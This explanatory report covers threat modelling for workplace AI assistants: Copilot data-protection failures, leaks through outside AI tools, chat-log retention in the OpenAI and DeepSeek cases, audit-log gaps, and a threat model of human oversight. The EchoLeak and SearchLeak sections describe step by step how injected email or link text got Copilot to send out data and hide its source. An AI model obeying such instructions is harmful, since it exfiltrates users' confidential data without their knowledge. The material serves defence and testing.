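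Purpose limits can be simple. For example, Microsoft lets companies label emails and documents as confidential and set a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from processing them, even for people who have permission to read them. In early 2026 this control failed, and Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft attributed the failure to a "code issue". Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, Microsoft's advisory is dated 3 February, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February. Office365ITPros points out that confidential emails naturally end up in Sent Items, so testing that folder would have been easy.

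Microsoft told ITPro, for *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see. That is plausible, since the emails were the users' own. Microsoft also said that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact", which is harder to accept, because the companies had a policy that Copilot should skip these emails and it did not. A threat model that counts only unauthorised access would miss this failure. The practical danger is that a summary can carry confidential text into a new document that lacks the original's label.

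Even when Copilot is blocked from disclosing a file's contents, its reply can leak a little information. Office365ITPros labelled a test email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" as confidential and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. This was harmless because the tester had written the email, but a similar reply about someone else's file would confirm that the file exists, as with the disciplinary record in the HR example.

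A company can set stricter purpose limits by giving staff separate assistants for separate tasks, each with its own sources. The software can enforce which sources an assistant searches, but it cannot detect whether someone is using the sick-leave assistant to choose whom to promote. Separate assistants are also less useful than a single one, because people often want an answer that draws on everything they are allowed to read.

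**Permission reviews** address oversharing by finding and correcting access settings that are too broad. Microsoft's assessment tool looks for sites that the whole organisation can open, documents without labels, and confidential files that large groups can reach. Site owners then have to tighten the settings. Microsoft advises companies to review their most sensitive sites first and to repeat the reviews, because staff keep creating files, joining groups and sharing links. A file overshared the day after a review may stay exposed until the next one.

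Fixing the settings will also take away access some employees had come to rely on. Administrators can instead remove a SharePoint site from the index, but that removes it from ordinary search as well, so people with a good reason to use the site will find it harder to locate anything there.

A company could test its permissions with a dummy account that has the access of a typical new employee. Testers would ask Copilot questions a real employee might ask, about goals, pay, job security and office plans, and check which files it used. If it used a file that a new employee should not see, a setting needs fixing. Testers could also split an invented secret across three open documents and see whether Copilot puts the parts together. Neither test proves that the remaining files are safe, but both are easy to run and follow the same route as a real leak.

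### Company data in outside AI tools

Checks on Copilot's searches don't stop an employee from copying text from a file she is allowed to open and pasting it into an outside chatbot. The text then goes to another company, whose rules and legal duties affect how long the text is kept.

Many security staff worry more about data leaking through AI tools than about attacks. The technical publisher O'Reilly surveyed 209 security professionals in September 2026 for Loukides's *The State of AI Security* (2026). Markovic (2026), in *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*, reports that 49 percent of them named leaks through commercial AI tools among their main concerns, and the same share named staff trusting unchecked AI output. About a quarter named AI-generated phishing, though 55 percent had encountered it in the past year. Eleven percent named prompt injection,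 which the practitioners who voted on OWASP's list ranked first. The two groups may have had different things in mind, since OWASP's list concerns applications built on language models and O'Reilly's survey also covered how staff use AI.

More than half of O'Reilly's respondents said that co-workers at least occasionally put sensitive data into unapproved AI tools. These answers are impressions of what colleagues do, and it is unclear what counted as "sensitive" because Markovic paraphrases the questions. The sample may also include people with only a small role in security, because O'Reilly's *Security & AI Practitioner Survey*, apparently the form used, screens people with the question "Are you involved with cybersecurity as part of your job?" With 209 respondents, the margin of error on the 49 percent figure would be about 7 points either way even if O'Reilly had chosen them at random.

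A comprehensive AI policy may reduce the use of unapproved tools. Among respondents whose companies had one, 17 percent called such use widespread, compared with 35 percent where the policy was basic. The figure was also close to 35 percent at companies with no policy, which suggests that a basic policy achieves very little. But companies with comprehensive policies may also block more websites or provide better approved tools, which could explain part of the difference.

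Palmer (2026), in *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*, reports a 93 percent rise in employees' attempts to upload sensitive data. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that the average user became more careless, because the number of people using AI tools at work may also have nearly doubled. The total amount of data at risk would still have grown.

Employees can also expose sensitive data through approved tools. BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data theft, commissioned a survey of 400 IT security decision-makers at British and American companies with more than 500 employees. *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 47 percent had experienced exposure of sensitive data through AI tools, and that 77 percent of the affected organisations said an approved tool was involved. BlackFog benefits from alarming figures,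 and "exposure" could mean anything from one pasted phone number to a whole customer database. The 77 percent also does not show that approved tools are riskier, since they may be the ones employees use most. But it suggests that many exposures would continue even if unapproved tools were banned. A company should therefore specify which kinds of data may go into each approved tool, and its system diagram needs an arrow from the employee to every outside AI service that staff use, including banned ones.

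## EchoLeak and SearchLeak: when the model's output carries data out

An AI assistant can leak company data even if no employee pastes it anywhere. In June 2025 security researchers published EchoLeak, an attack in which an email from a stranger could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out data from the recipient's files and messages. The recipient did not have to open the email or click on anything. A year later, another team published SearchLeak, which needed one click on a genuine Microsoft link. In both attacks the data left through Copilot's answer. Microsoft has fixed both flaws.

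### How EchoLeak worked

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), by the head of the Aim Security team that found the flaw, gives the fullest account. The attack began with an email containing a prompt injection. Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injections. The researchers got past it by wording the email as a request to its human reader and never mentioning AI. Office email is full of requests to collect information, so a classifier that blocked them all would be useless.

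The email then had to reach the model. Copilot retrieves only passages that seem relevant to the employee's question, so the researchers wrote one long email with sections on many common workplace topics. Copilot retrieved it in response to questions on various subjects.

At that point the model's input held the stranger's email alongside internal material the employee could open. Following the email's instructions, the model picked out the most sensitive detail and wrote it into a web address on the attacker's server. When a browser requests an address, the server receives that address and can log it, so the attacker could then read the secret in the server's log.

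Three obstacles remained:

- **The link filter.** Copilot's software removed links to outside sites from answers. But the text format it used allows several ways of writing a link, and the filter missed some of them.
- **The click.** An employee might not click on a strange link. The researchers had Copilot write an image instead, because browsers load images automatically.
- **The list of permitted sites.** Copilot's web page had a content security policy, which tells the browser where it may load images from. The attacker's server was not on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and one Teams service would fetch any address it received. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams passed the secret to the attacker's server.

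The email also told its "recipient" never to mention it, so Copilot's answer did not cite it as a source. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public material, says the employee would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Reddy and Gujral's timeline. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Ravia knew of no setting that customers' administrators could have used to prevent the attack in the meantime.

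### What changed in SearchLeak

SearchLeak started from a link instead of an email. Copilot's search page accepts a question in its web address, so a link can open the page with a question already entered. *SearchLeak* (2026), by Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, explains that Copilot treated this text as instructions as well as a search query. The link led to a real Microsoft site, so ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to block it.

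Microsoft guarded against dangerous formatting in answers by displaying them as plain text. But the software applied this safeguard only once the answer was complete, and the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so an image near the start could load before the safeguard took effect. Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of two events happens first.

The image request then went to Bing, which was on the list of permitted sites. Bing's image search fetches any picture address it receives, so it passed the data on as Teams had done in EchoLeak. In Varonis's example, the data was the subject line of an email, which can contain a one-time security code. Varonis says the attack could also reach meeting details and files.

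| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of the instructions** | Email from outside | Link to Copilot's search page |
| **What the employee had to do** | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Click the link |
| **Why the output check failed** | It missed some ways of writing a link | It ran after the image had loaded |
| **Service that passed the data on** | Teams | Bing |
| **Microsoft's severity score, out of 10** | 9.3 | 6.5 |

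SearchLeak's severity score is much lower than EchoLeak's, mostly because the two were scored inconsistently. The EchoLeak entry in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists both Microsoft's score of 9.3 and NIST's score of 7.5. NIST's ratings for EchoLeak match Microsoft's ratings for SearchLeak, given in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on every criterion except the click, which therefore accounts for one point of the gap. The other 1.8 points arise because Microsoft judged that EchoLeak affected systems beyond the flawed component and slightly damaged integrity, and made neither judgement about SearchLeak. It's hard to see why only one of them would count as affecting other systems, since both sent company data through a second Microsoft service to a stranger.

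Microsoft's advisory describes SearchLeak as "fully mitigated", with no known exploitation and nothing for customers to do. It doesn't explain what Microsoft changed, so customers cannot tell whether the fix covers similar attacks.

There is some reason to doubt it. On 3 December 2026 the team that discovered EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Copilot that need no click (Simonovich, *ReLeak*, 2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that they sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file and program code. Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that the image request went through Bing again, months after Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak. The request may have used a different Bing feature, but data could evidently still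 leave through Bing.

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the Cato researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products and so benefits from that message, but three new working attacks are good evidence for it.

### Why encryption and permissions did not help

Encryption protects data on its way between two computers, but in these attacks the attacker's server was one of the two, so it received the data in readable form. Encrypting the stored files made no difference either, because Copilot has to read them to answer questions.

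Database permissions did not stop the attack because Copilot searches with the employee's rights, and the attacker never tried to open a file. Fixing oversharing would reduce how much an attacker could take, but even employees with correctly set permissions can access email that is worth stealing.

Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy named it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using the example of a compiler that could write to a protected directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user without that right told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

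In EchoLeak, the stranger who sent the email corresponds to that user, and Copilot corresponds to the compiler. Ravia makes a similar comparison to a low-privilege program that gets a more privileged one to open files for it, and calls the AI version an "LLM scope violation". *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security, also pairs prompt injection with confused deputy attacks.

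A conventional program can avoid the problem by checking each request against the rights of whoever made it. A language model cannot reliably distinguish the employee's question from the stranger's instructions, but the software around it can track where each text came from. That software could follow the rule David C relays by lowering the assistant's privileges to the stranger's level. Reddy and Gujral propose a milder version in which the assistant answers from internal sources by default and uses outside email only when the employee asks for it. Either rule makes the assistant less useful, for example to someone preparing for a negotiation who wants the supplier's emails and the company's own notes in the same answer.

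Willison (2025), in a blog note with the same title as Ravia's article, offers a simpler test. A system is open to this kind of theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out. He had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products, so EchoLeak was less novel than Ravia's title implies. In threat modelling, a team can apply the test to each feature and remove whichever of the three that feature needs least. For an office assistant, this will often be the ability to send data out, since few answers need a picture from an outside website.

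The data flow diagram therefore has to show how data can leave. If the last arrow runs from Copilot to the employee, the diagram omits the browser, which makes its own requests, and services such as Teams and Bing, which make further requests on the browser's behalf. The diagram should also show which computer makes each request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that also began with an email. In ShadowLeak, the provider's servers made the request, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and laptops might have seen nothing.

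### Output that other software trusts

GCVE's entry classifies EchoLeak as a failure to neutralise output before a "downstream component" uses it. OWASP calls this weakness in AI systems improper output handling. The component in EchoLeak was a browser, but it could also be a database, a program that runs code, or even a person, such as a clinician who follows wrong advice. The harm does not require an attacker, since a model can write a destructive command by mistake.

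Suppose a finance assistant turns questions into SQL queries and runs them. A clerk asks it to clear the list of late payments from the screen, and the model writes a query that deletes the payment records. Database permissions are a good defence here, because the database will refuse the deletion if the assistant's account has read-only access to just the tables the clerk may see. But a permitted query can still be wrong. If it counts each invoice twice, it is still valid, so the database runs it and the clerk reports twice the true debt. Checks on the form of an output cannot catch that, so someone has to compare the answer with a figure they already trust.

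Some assistants also write and run code, for example to draw a chart. This code usually runs in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it from reaching company files or the internet. According to AIAIAI.FYI, a documented block on outbound traffic from Copilot's sandbox failed in ReLeak. A company that builds its own sandbox can test its block by running a harmless program inside the sandbox that tries to contact a test server.

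**Invented package names** are a less obvious danger. Programmers often install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, from public registries where almost anyone can publish under an unused name. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Without any access to a programmer's AI system, an attacker can ask a model many programming questions, note the package names it invents and publish malicious code under one of them. The next programmer who follows the model's recommendation then installs the attacker's code.

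Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often this happens in *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked the recommended packages against lists from the public registries. Of the 2.23 million package names, about 440,000 (19.7 percent) did not exist. The average rate was at least 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones.

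The attack works best if a model invents the same name repeatedly, because the attacker can then predict what other people will see. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each ten more times. About 43 percent of the invented names recurred in all ten runs, while 39 percent never reappeared. An attacker could therefore find the names that recur reliably by asking the same question a few times.

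The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so its rates are a poor guide to how often current models invent package names. The study could also have undercounted, since it would have treated an invented name as real if an attacker had already registered it. Even if only one name in 1,000 is invented, coding agents that choose 20,000 packages a year will try to install 20 that the model made up. Most of those attempts will fail because nobody has registered the name.

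Checking that a package exists before installing it stops only the harmless cases, because a package that an attacker has registered does exist. A list of approved packages is much safer, since a newly registered name will not be on it, but programmers have to wait for someone to review each new package. Retraining the model helps less. Spracklen and colleagues cut the rate at which one model recommended nonexistent packages from about 16 percent to under 3 percent by training it further on real packages, but it then wrote worse code.

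### How well the controls work

The general rule is to treat a model's output as untrusted input and check it as carefully as text that a stranger types into a web form. Reddy and Gujral judged which of eight controls would block each of six elements of EchoLeak. They expected strict limits on links and image sources to stop the automatic theft of data, but did not expect methods that only mark or separate untrusted text to do so. These are reasoned guesses, because they ran no experiments, although one sentence in their paper mentions "our tests".

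The record of real attacks is better evidence, although it mostly shows how controls fail.

**Restricting links and images** is the most direct control because it blocks the route out for data, whatever the model has written. Its effectiveness depends on the list of permitted sites. Microsoft's list, which Ravia published in 2025, had about 30 entries, including Bing. Checking it after EchoLeak for other services that fetch addresses on request could have revealed the route that SearchLeak used a year later. Varonis now recommends this review. A shorter list is easier to check, and an assistant that displays no outside images needs no list of permitted image sites.

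**Filtering the output** can work if the filter runs before anything else uses the text. SearchLeak succeeded because the filter ran too late. Holding back the whole answer until it is complete would fix this, but employees would wait longer. The software could instead show ordinary words immediately and hold back only images and links, which can trigger a request. It should also permit a few known kinds of formatting and discard the rest. The link filter that EchoLeak bypassed looked for forbidden links instead, so it missed those written in a form its developers hadn't considered.

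**Marking untrusted text** makes the model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez et al., 2024) reported that marking cut the success rate of attacks from over 50 percent to under 2 percent, but those attacks were not designed to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) adapted attacks to each of twelve published defences, including this one, and the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Marking takes little effort and stops careless attackers, so it's worth having, but a company shouldn't rely on it to protect anything important.

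Asking the employee before the assistant contacts an outside site would have interrupted both attacks. Reddy and Gujral rate human approval above almost every other control in their comparison. But they assume the person will notice something wrong, and a request to load a picture from Teams or Bing would look harmless to most people. Approval works better when requests are rare and the screen shows the full address, including the data in it.

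A company can test these controls together. Testers put a made-up secret in a dummy employee's mailbox and send that mailbox emails with hidden instructions. They then ask the assistant ordinary questions and search for the secret in the log of a server they control. The log will show the leak whether the request came from the employee's browser, from Teams or from the AI provider's own computers. For a hosted product such as Copilot, the company should first check that the provider's rules allow the test.

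## Chat records in OpenAI, DeepSeek and Microsoft cases

Detecting and tracing an attack such as EchoLeak requires a record of what the assistant read and wrote. That record also contains whatever employees typed, so it needs protection from theft, and a court can demand it. In 2025 a US court made OpenAI keep chats it would have deleted, a security company found DeepSeek's chat logs open to the internet, and a researcher noticed that Microsoft's audit log omitted some of the files Copilot had read.

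### What an assistant records

| Record | What it can tell an investigator | What it can reveal to other readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Who asked for what, and when | Health worries, complaints about a manager, pasted documents |
| Retrieved text | Which document supplied a false or malicious sentence | Passages from files the reader has no right to open |
| Output | What answer the employee saw | Summaries that bring scattered secrets together |
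| Tool call | What an agent did, for whom and with whose approval | Customer names, payment details, sometimes passwords |
| Feedback | Which answers staff marked as wrong | Comments that repeat the original question |

OWASP's *Input threats* recommends logging only each retrieved passage's identifier and hash, so that the log doesn't contain copies of restricted files. A hash is a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. An investigator must open the original file to read the passage, so the usual permissions apply, and can use the hash to check whether anyone has edited the passage since. This works only if the company keeps old versions of its files, since nobody can rebuild a passage from its hash. Hashing also protects short, predictable text poorly, because someone could hash every plausible salary and look for a match.

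Engineers also copy logs into monitoring tools, backups and sets of test questions, and the vendor of a hosted assistant may keep its own copy. Each copy has its own readers and its own deletion date, if any. A system diagram with a single box marked "log" therefore omits most of the copies.

### A court order to keep and hand over chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other publishers brought similar cases. ChatGPT's logs could show how often the chatbot reproduced the publishers' work. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve all of the logs, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had not said whether it would set those chats aside. In her *Order* (2025) of 13 May, Wang directed the company to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise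 be deleted", even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

According to Willison, the order covered temporary chats and outputs sent to businesses whose own software calls OpenAI's models. OpenAI had previously kept both for 30 days. MediaPost's *Lawsuit Fatigue* (2025) reported that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order that summer.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), except for accounts linked to web domains that the publishers named. OpenAI also agreed to keep the data it had already preserved, apart from chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. A temporary chat that someone in Chicago had in June 2025 may therefore still exist, although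 OpenAI's normal policy would have deleted it within about a month.

The publishers also asked to read 120 million chats. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, and the publishers accepted that as a start. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang's *Order* of November 2025 required OpenAI to hand over all 20 million. In Wang's view, OpenAI had not explained why an existing court order restricting the use of evidence, together with the removal of personal details, would fail to protect its users.

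OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that more than 99.99 percent of the chats had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT's outputs copied articles. That would leave fewer than 2,000 related chats. Stein rejected the objection in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that unrelated chats could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. Stein also noted that users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the government had tapped.

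The law firm Anderson Kill says the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and ChatGPT Enterprise chats. An employee who used a personal account for work in those years could have a chat in the sample without the employer knowing. Any one chat is unlikely to be in it, since OpenAI holds tens of billions. A company that pays for a business product should still find out what the vendor stores, for how long, and what happens if a court asks for it.

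In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million chats, again with personal details removed (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). The larger set consisted of copies, which the publishers say OpenAI had assembled by June 2023 to evaluate ChatGPT (News Plaintiffs, 2026). A threat model that covered only the main log would have omitted these copies.

The publishers' July 2026 motion asks the court to penalise OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and misstating its ability to search them. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The motion appears to be still pending. The court had also not ruled on fair use by 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*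 (2026).

Encryption doesn't help here, because the company that has to hand over the data also holds the keys. A company can avoid storing text it doesn't need, and make sure it can stop deleting one set of records without having to keep everything. The second is hard to do. According to the publishers, routine deletion removed about 5 percent of the chats chosen for the 20-million-chat sample before OpenAI delivered it, and OpenAI had to replace them.

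### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, examined the internet-facing systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab. Within minutes they found a database that anyone could query without a password. One table held more than a million log entries, which Wiz reports included plain-text chats, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Engineers keep operational logs like this one to find faults, and it is easy to forget that they contain customers' conversations.

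A password would have prevented this failure, so even a narrow threat model covers it if the analyst has listed the log as a data store. The database also gave visitors full control, so an intruder could probably have changed or deleted entries as well as read them. The keys might have opened other systems too.

A 30-day retention limit would not have deleted any of the exposed entries. The oldest dated from 6 January, and Fortune (2025) reported the exposure on 31 January, so no entry was more than 25 days old by then.

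DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz says its researchers only listed what was there. It is unclear whether anyone else had already copied the entries, and closing the database would not have deleted any copies.

### Missing entries in Copilot's audit log

Microsoft's audit log is supposed to record who opened which file, including when Copilot reads a file for an employee. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, found that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without creating a log entry. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* says that this happened by accident and that an employee could also cause it on purpose.

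An employee about to join a competitor could therefore have had Copilot summarise customer files without the usual log entry. The employee was allowed to open the files, so the log was the control that should have exposed the misuse.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it in August 2025, but told Pistachio that it had no plans to inform customers. According to Pistachio, Michael Bargury of Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier, and heise online's *AI assistant* also reports that Microsoft had known for months. The fix could not restore entries that Copilot had never written. The absence of a Copilot entry before 18 August 2025 is therefore weak evidence that nobody used Copilot to read a file, and an investigator who doesn't know about the flaw could easily clear the wrong person.

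Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, also had a logging gap. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that four kinds of administrative change to an agent had left no log entry after 24 hours. Microsoft fixed the logging of all four by October 2025, but two were missing from the log again in November. Logging of those two was still unreliable in March 2026, when Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

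Any customer can copy Datadog's method. A tester opens a dummy file through the assistant, changes a harmless setting, waits a day and checks that the log has recorded both actions. The company should repeat the test about once a month, because logging that worked before may later fail.

### How long to keep the records

If a company's 2,000 staff each send 15 prompts a day, the assistant creates 30,000 records a day:

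30,000 × 30 days = 900,000 records

30,000 × 365 days = 10,950,000 records

Anyone who copies the whole log gets about twelve times as much if the company keeps records for a year instead of a month. (The sum assumes that people use the assistant every day, so a real office would have somewhat fewer.)

But the longer log is also more useful to an investigator. If an employee takes customer data in January and the company hears about it in June, a 30-day log will contain nothing from January. OWASP recommends forensic holds, which suspend routine deletion during an investigation, but these protect only records that still exist when the investigation starts.

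The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets companies keep personal data only for as long as they need it, but the AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require a system's provider and the organisation using it to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 12 sets no period for keeping records, although OWASP's page says that it expects them to cover "multiple years".

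An assistant that only explains the leave policy is unlikely to count as high-risk, while one that evaluates job applicants generally does. As passed in 2024, the Act applied the duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A company should check which date now applies to its system before relying on the later ones.

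At 30,000 records a day, six months of logs comes to about 5.5 million records. They need not all be full conversations, since Article 12 requires logging of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, and it prescribes exact contents only for remote biometric identification. One reasonable compromise is to delete the text after 30 days and keep a shorter entry for longer, listing the user, time, model version and identifiers of the documents retrieved. That entry is still sensitive because it could show that a named employee had looked up the harassment procedure.

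### Four ways to protect a log

Redaction can remove too much or too little. When OpenAI first delivered the 20 million chats in December 2025, its software had made over 19 billion redactions, which Wang put at more than a thousand per chat. According to the publishers' motion, Wang called the result "unusable". In January, OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions.

Removing too little is harder to notice. Software can recognise most names and phone numbers, but a prompt that begins "I'm the only pharmacist at our Aberdeen branch" identifies its writer without either. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million web searches with a number in place of each user's name, and two New York Times reporters worked out from the searches alone that one user was a 62-year-old woman in Georgia. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, an opinion piece, raises the same concern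 about the chats in the OpenAI case. The AOL episode is good evidence that this can happen, but not of how many ChatGPT users someone could identify.

Even accurate software misses many records at this scale. If 5 percent of the 900,000 records contain personal details and the software catches 99 percent of those, 450 records will still expose someone. In a year's records, about 5,500 will. A company testing its software should plant indirect descriptions like the pharmacist's as well as names.

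The best first step is probably to separate access to conversations from access to other log data. Support staff can usually diagnose a fault from the time, the error code and the model version, so few of them need to read conversations. The company can keep the text in a separate store, require a second person's approval to open it, and log each time someone opens it. Even a basic version with a password would have kept strangers out of DeepSeek's database, though these controls don't protect records from a court order.

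Short retention limits what a court can obtain if the company deleted the records before it had a duty to keep them. Once a company can expect a lawsuit, US law requires it to preserve relevant evidence. Deletion also has to cover backups and test sets, because others could still find copies there after the company has destroyed its own evidence.

**Tamper-evident storage** lets investigators see whether anyone has changed a record. In OWASP's version, software computes a hash of the prompt, the output and details such as the model version, then signs it. An independent service supplies the time, so someone with the signing key cannot backdate an entry. The log should also be stored where neither the agent nor its overseers can alter it. These measures would not have filled the gap in Copilot's log, because a signature can only be used to check entries that the software wrote.

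Permanent records can also clash with a duty to delete personal data. In many designs each entry includes the hash of the one before, so removing an entry breaks the chain. A company can avoid this by putting only hashes in the permanent chain and keeping the text in a store that allows deletion. To stop anyone guessing short text from its hash, the software can add a random value before hashing and delete that value along with the text. After deletion, the chain still shows that an exchange took place and when.

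## The German security office's threat model of human oversight

Logs help people find out afterwards what an AI system did, whereas human oversight is meant to prevent harm while the system is running. Overseers monitor the system and can correct, override or stop it. Ditz and colleagues, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and two research institutions, treat these overseers as targets in their threat model of human oversight, first published in September 2025. An attacker who bribes an overseer or steals their password may not need to break into the AI system.

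The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

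The postponement that the Commission proposed in 2025 is now law, and took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or, for products such as medical devices, in August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites, as one reason for the delay, the late arrival of technical standards for complying with the Act.

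### An eye clinic with the overseer in the diagram

Ditz and colleagues illustrate their method with an eye clinic. A scanner takes images of a patient's retina, and an AI system suggests a diagnosis and treatment. A doctor checks the suggestion and decides what to do.

Their data flow diagram has six elements. Users, superiors and an external advisory board are external entities. The AI system and the overseers' software are each a group of processes, and the overseers are a process too, because they act on the data instead of just receiving it. In the clinic these elements exchange the following:

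- **Users and the AI system.** Patients supply images of their eyes. Doctors, who are users as well as overseers, request particular views and receive the results.
- **The AI system and the overseer.** The doctor receives the classification and can ask for more data. In the general version, overseers can also correct the model's parameters or shut the system down.
- **The overseer and their software.** The software processes the images for the doctor and can highlight the areas that most influenced the classification.
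- **Patients and the overseer.** What a patient says in the consultation may show the doctor that the AI system's result is wrong.
- **Superiors and the overseer.** The chief physician and the business director give instructions and receive reports.
- **The advisory board and the overseer.** Outside medical bodies issue guidelines on diagnosis and treatment.

When drawing trust boundaries, Ditz and colleagues count the right to intervene as a privilege, like the right to write data. The doctor therefore ranks above the AI system, even if the system can open files that the doctor cannot. They use five privilege levels, for the advisory board, users, the AI system, overseers and superiors.

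The advisory board has no rights inside the system, but its guidelines can bind every doctor in the clinic. Someone who forged a guideline could mislead all the overseers at once without logging in to the system. The paper's summary table lists the board among the parts that spoofing can affect.

The entry points in the general model are the users' login, the overseers' login and the access that superiors have. Its exit points, through which data could leak, are the AI system's output, the response to an overseer's login and the reports to superiors. The clinic has further entry points, including its network and the scanner. A patient in front of the scanner can influence what it records without a password.

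### Four conditions that an attacker can break

The assets include the overseers' credentials, users' data, and the usual confidentiality, integrity and availability. Ditz and colleagues add four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, who argue that an overseer can reliably reduce risk only by meeting all four:

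- **Causal power** means that the overseer can change what the system does or what happens as a result. A broken stop button provides none, and neither does a workplace that routinely ignores the overseer's objections.
- **Epistemic access** means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose a response. The doctor doesn't need to understand every detail of the model, but does need to know when its result is unreliable.
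- **Self-control** means being able to choose an action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of monitoring self-driving cars, a job that could be so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions** means wanting to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three are together enough to make someone morally responsible. A clinic that gives a doctor no way to tell a good result from a bad one therefore cannot fairly hold the doctor responsible for missing the bad ones.

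Article 14 mostly concerns causal power and epistemic access. Its warning about automation bias is somewhat relevant to self-control, but the article doesn't mention what motivates the overseers or that someone might threaten them.

Listing the conditions as assets helps an analyst choose a remedy. A doctor might approve a false result because of a threat or a bribe, and the record would look the same. But coercion takes away the doctor's self-control, so the doctor needs a safe way to report the threat. Bribery changes the doctor's intentions, and a doctor who has taken money is unlikely to report it, so the clinic would do better to require staff to disclose conflicts of interest and have a second doctor approve important decisions.

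### STRIDE in the clinic

Ditz and colleagues give one clinical example of each of the six threat types in the STRIDE checklist. The countermeasures below come from their general summary.

| Threat | Example in the clinic | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A phishing email that seems to come from IT support obtains a doctor's remote-access password. | Training, encryption, intrusion detection |
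| Tampering | A patient wears contact lenses that look normal but make the AI system misread the scan. | Transparency about the system's components, simulated attacks by testers |
| Repudiation | A patient plugs a device that looks like a USB stick into the doctor's computer, and it types commands. | Simulated attacks, transparency, training on bribery and coercion |
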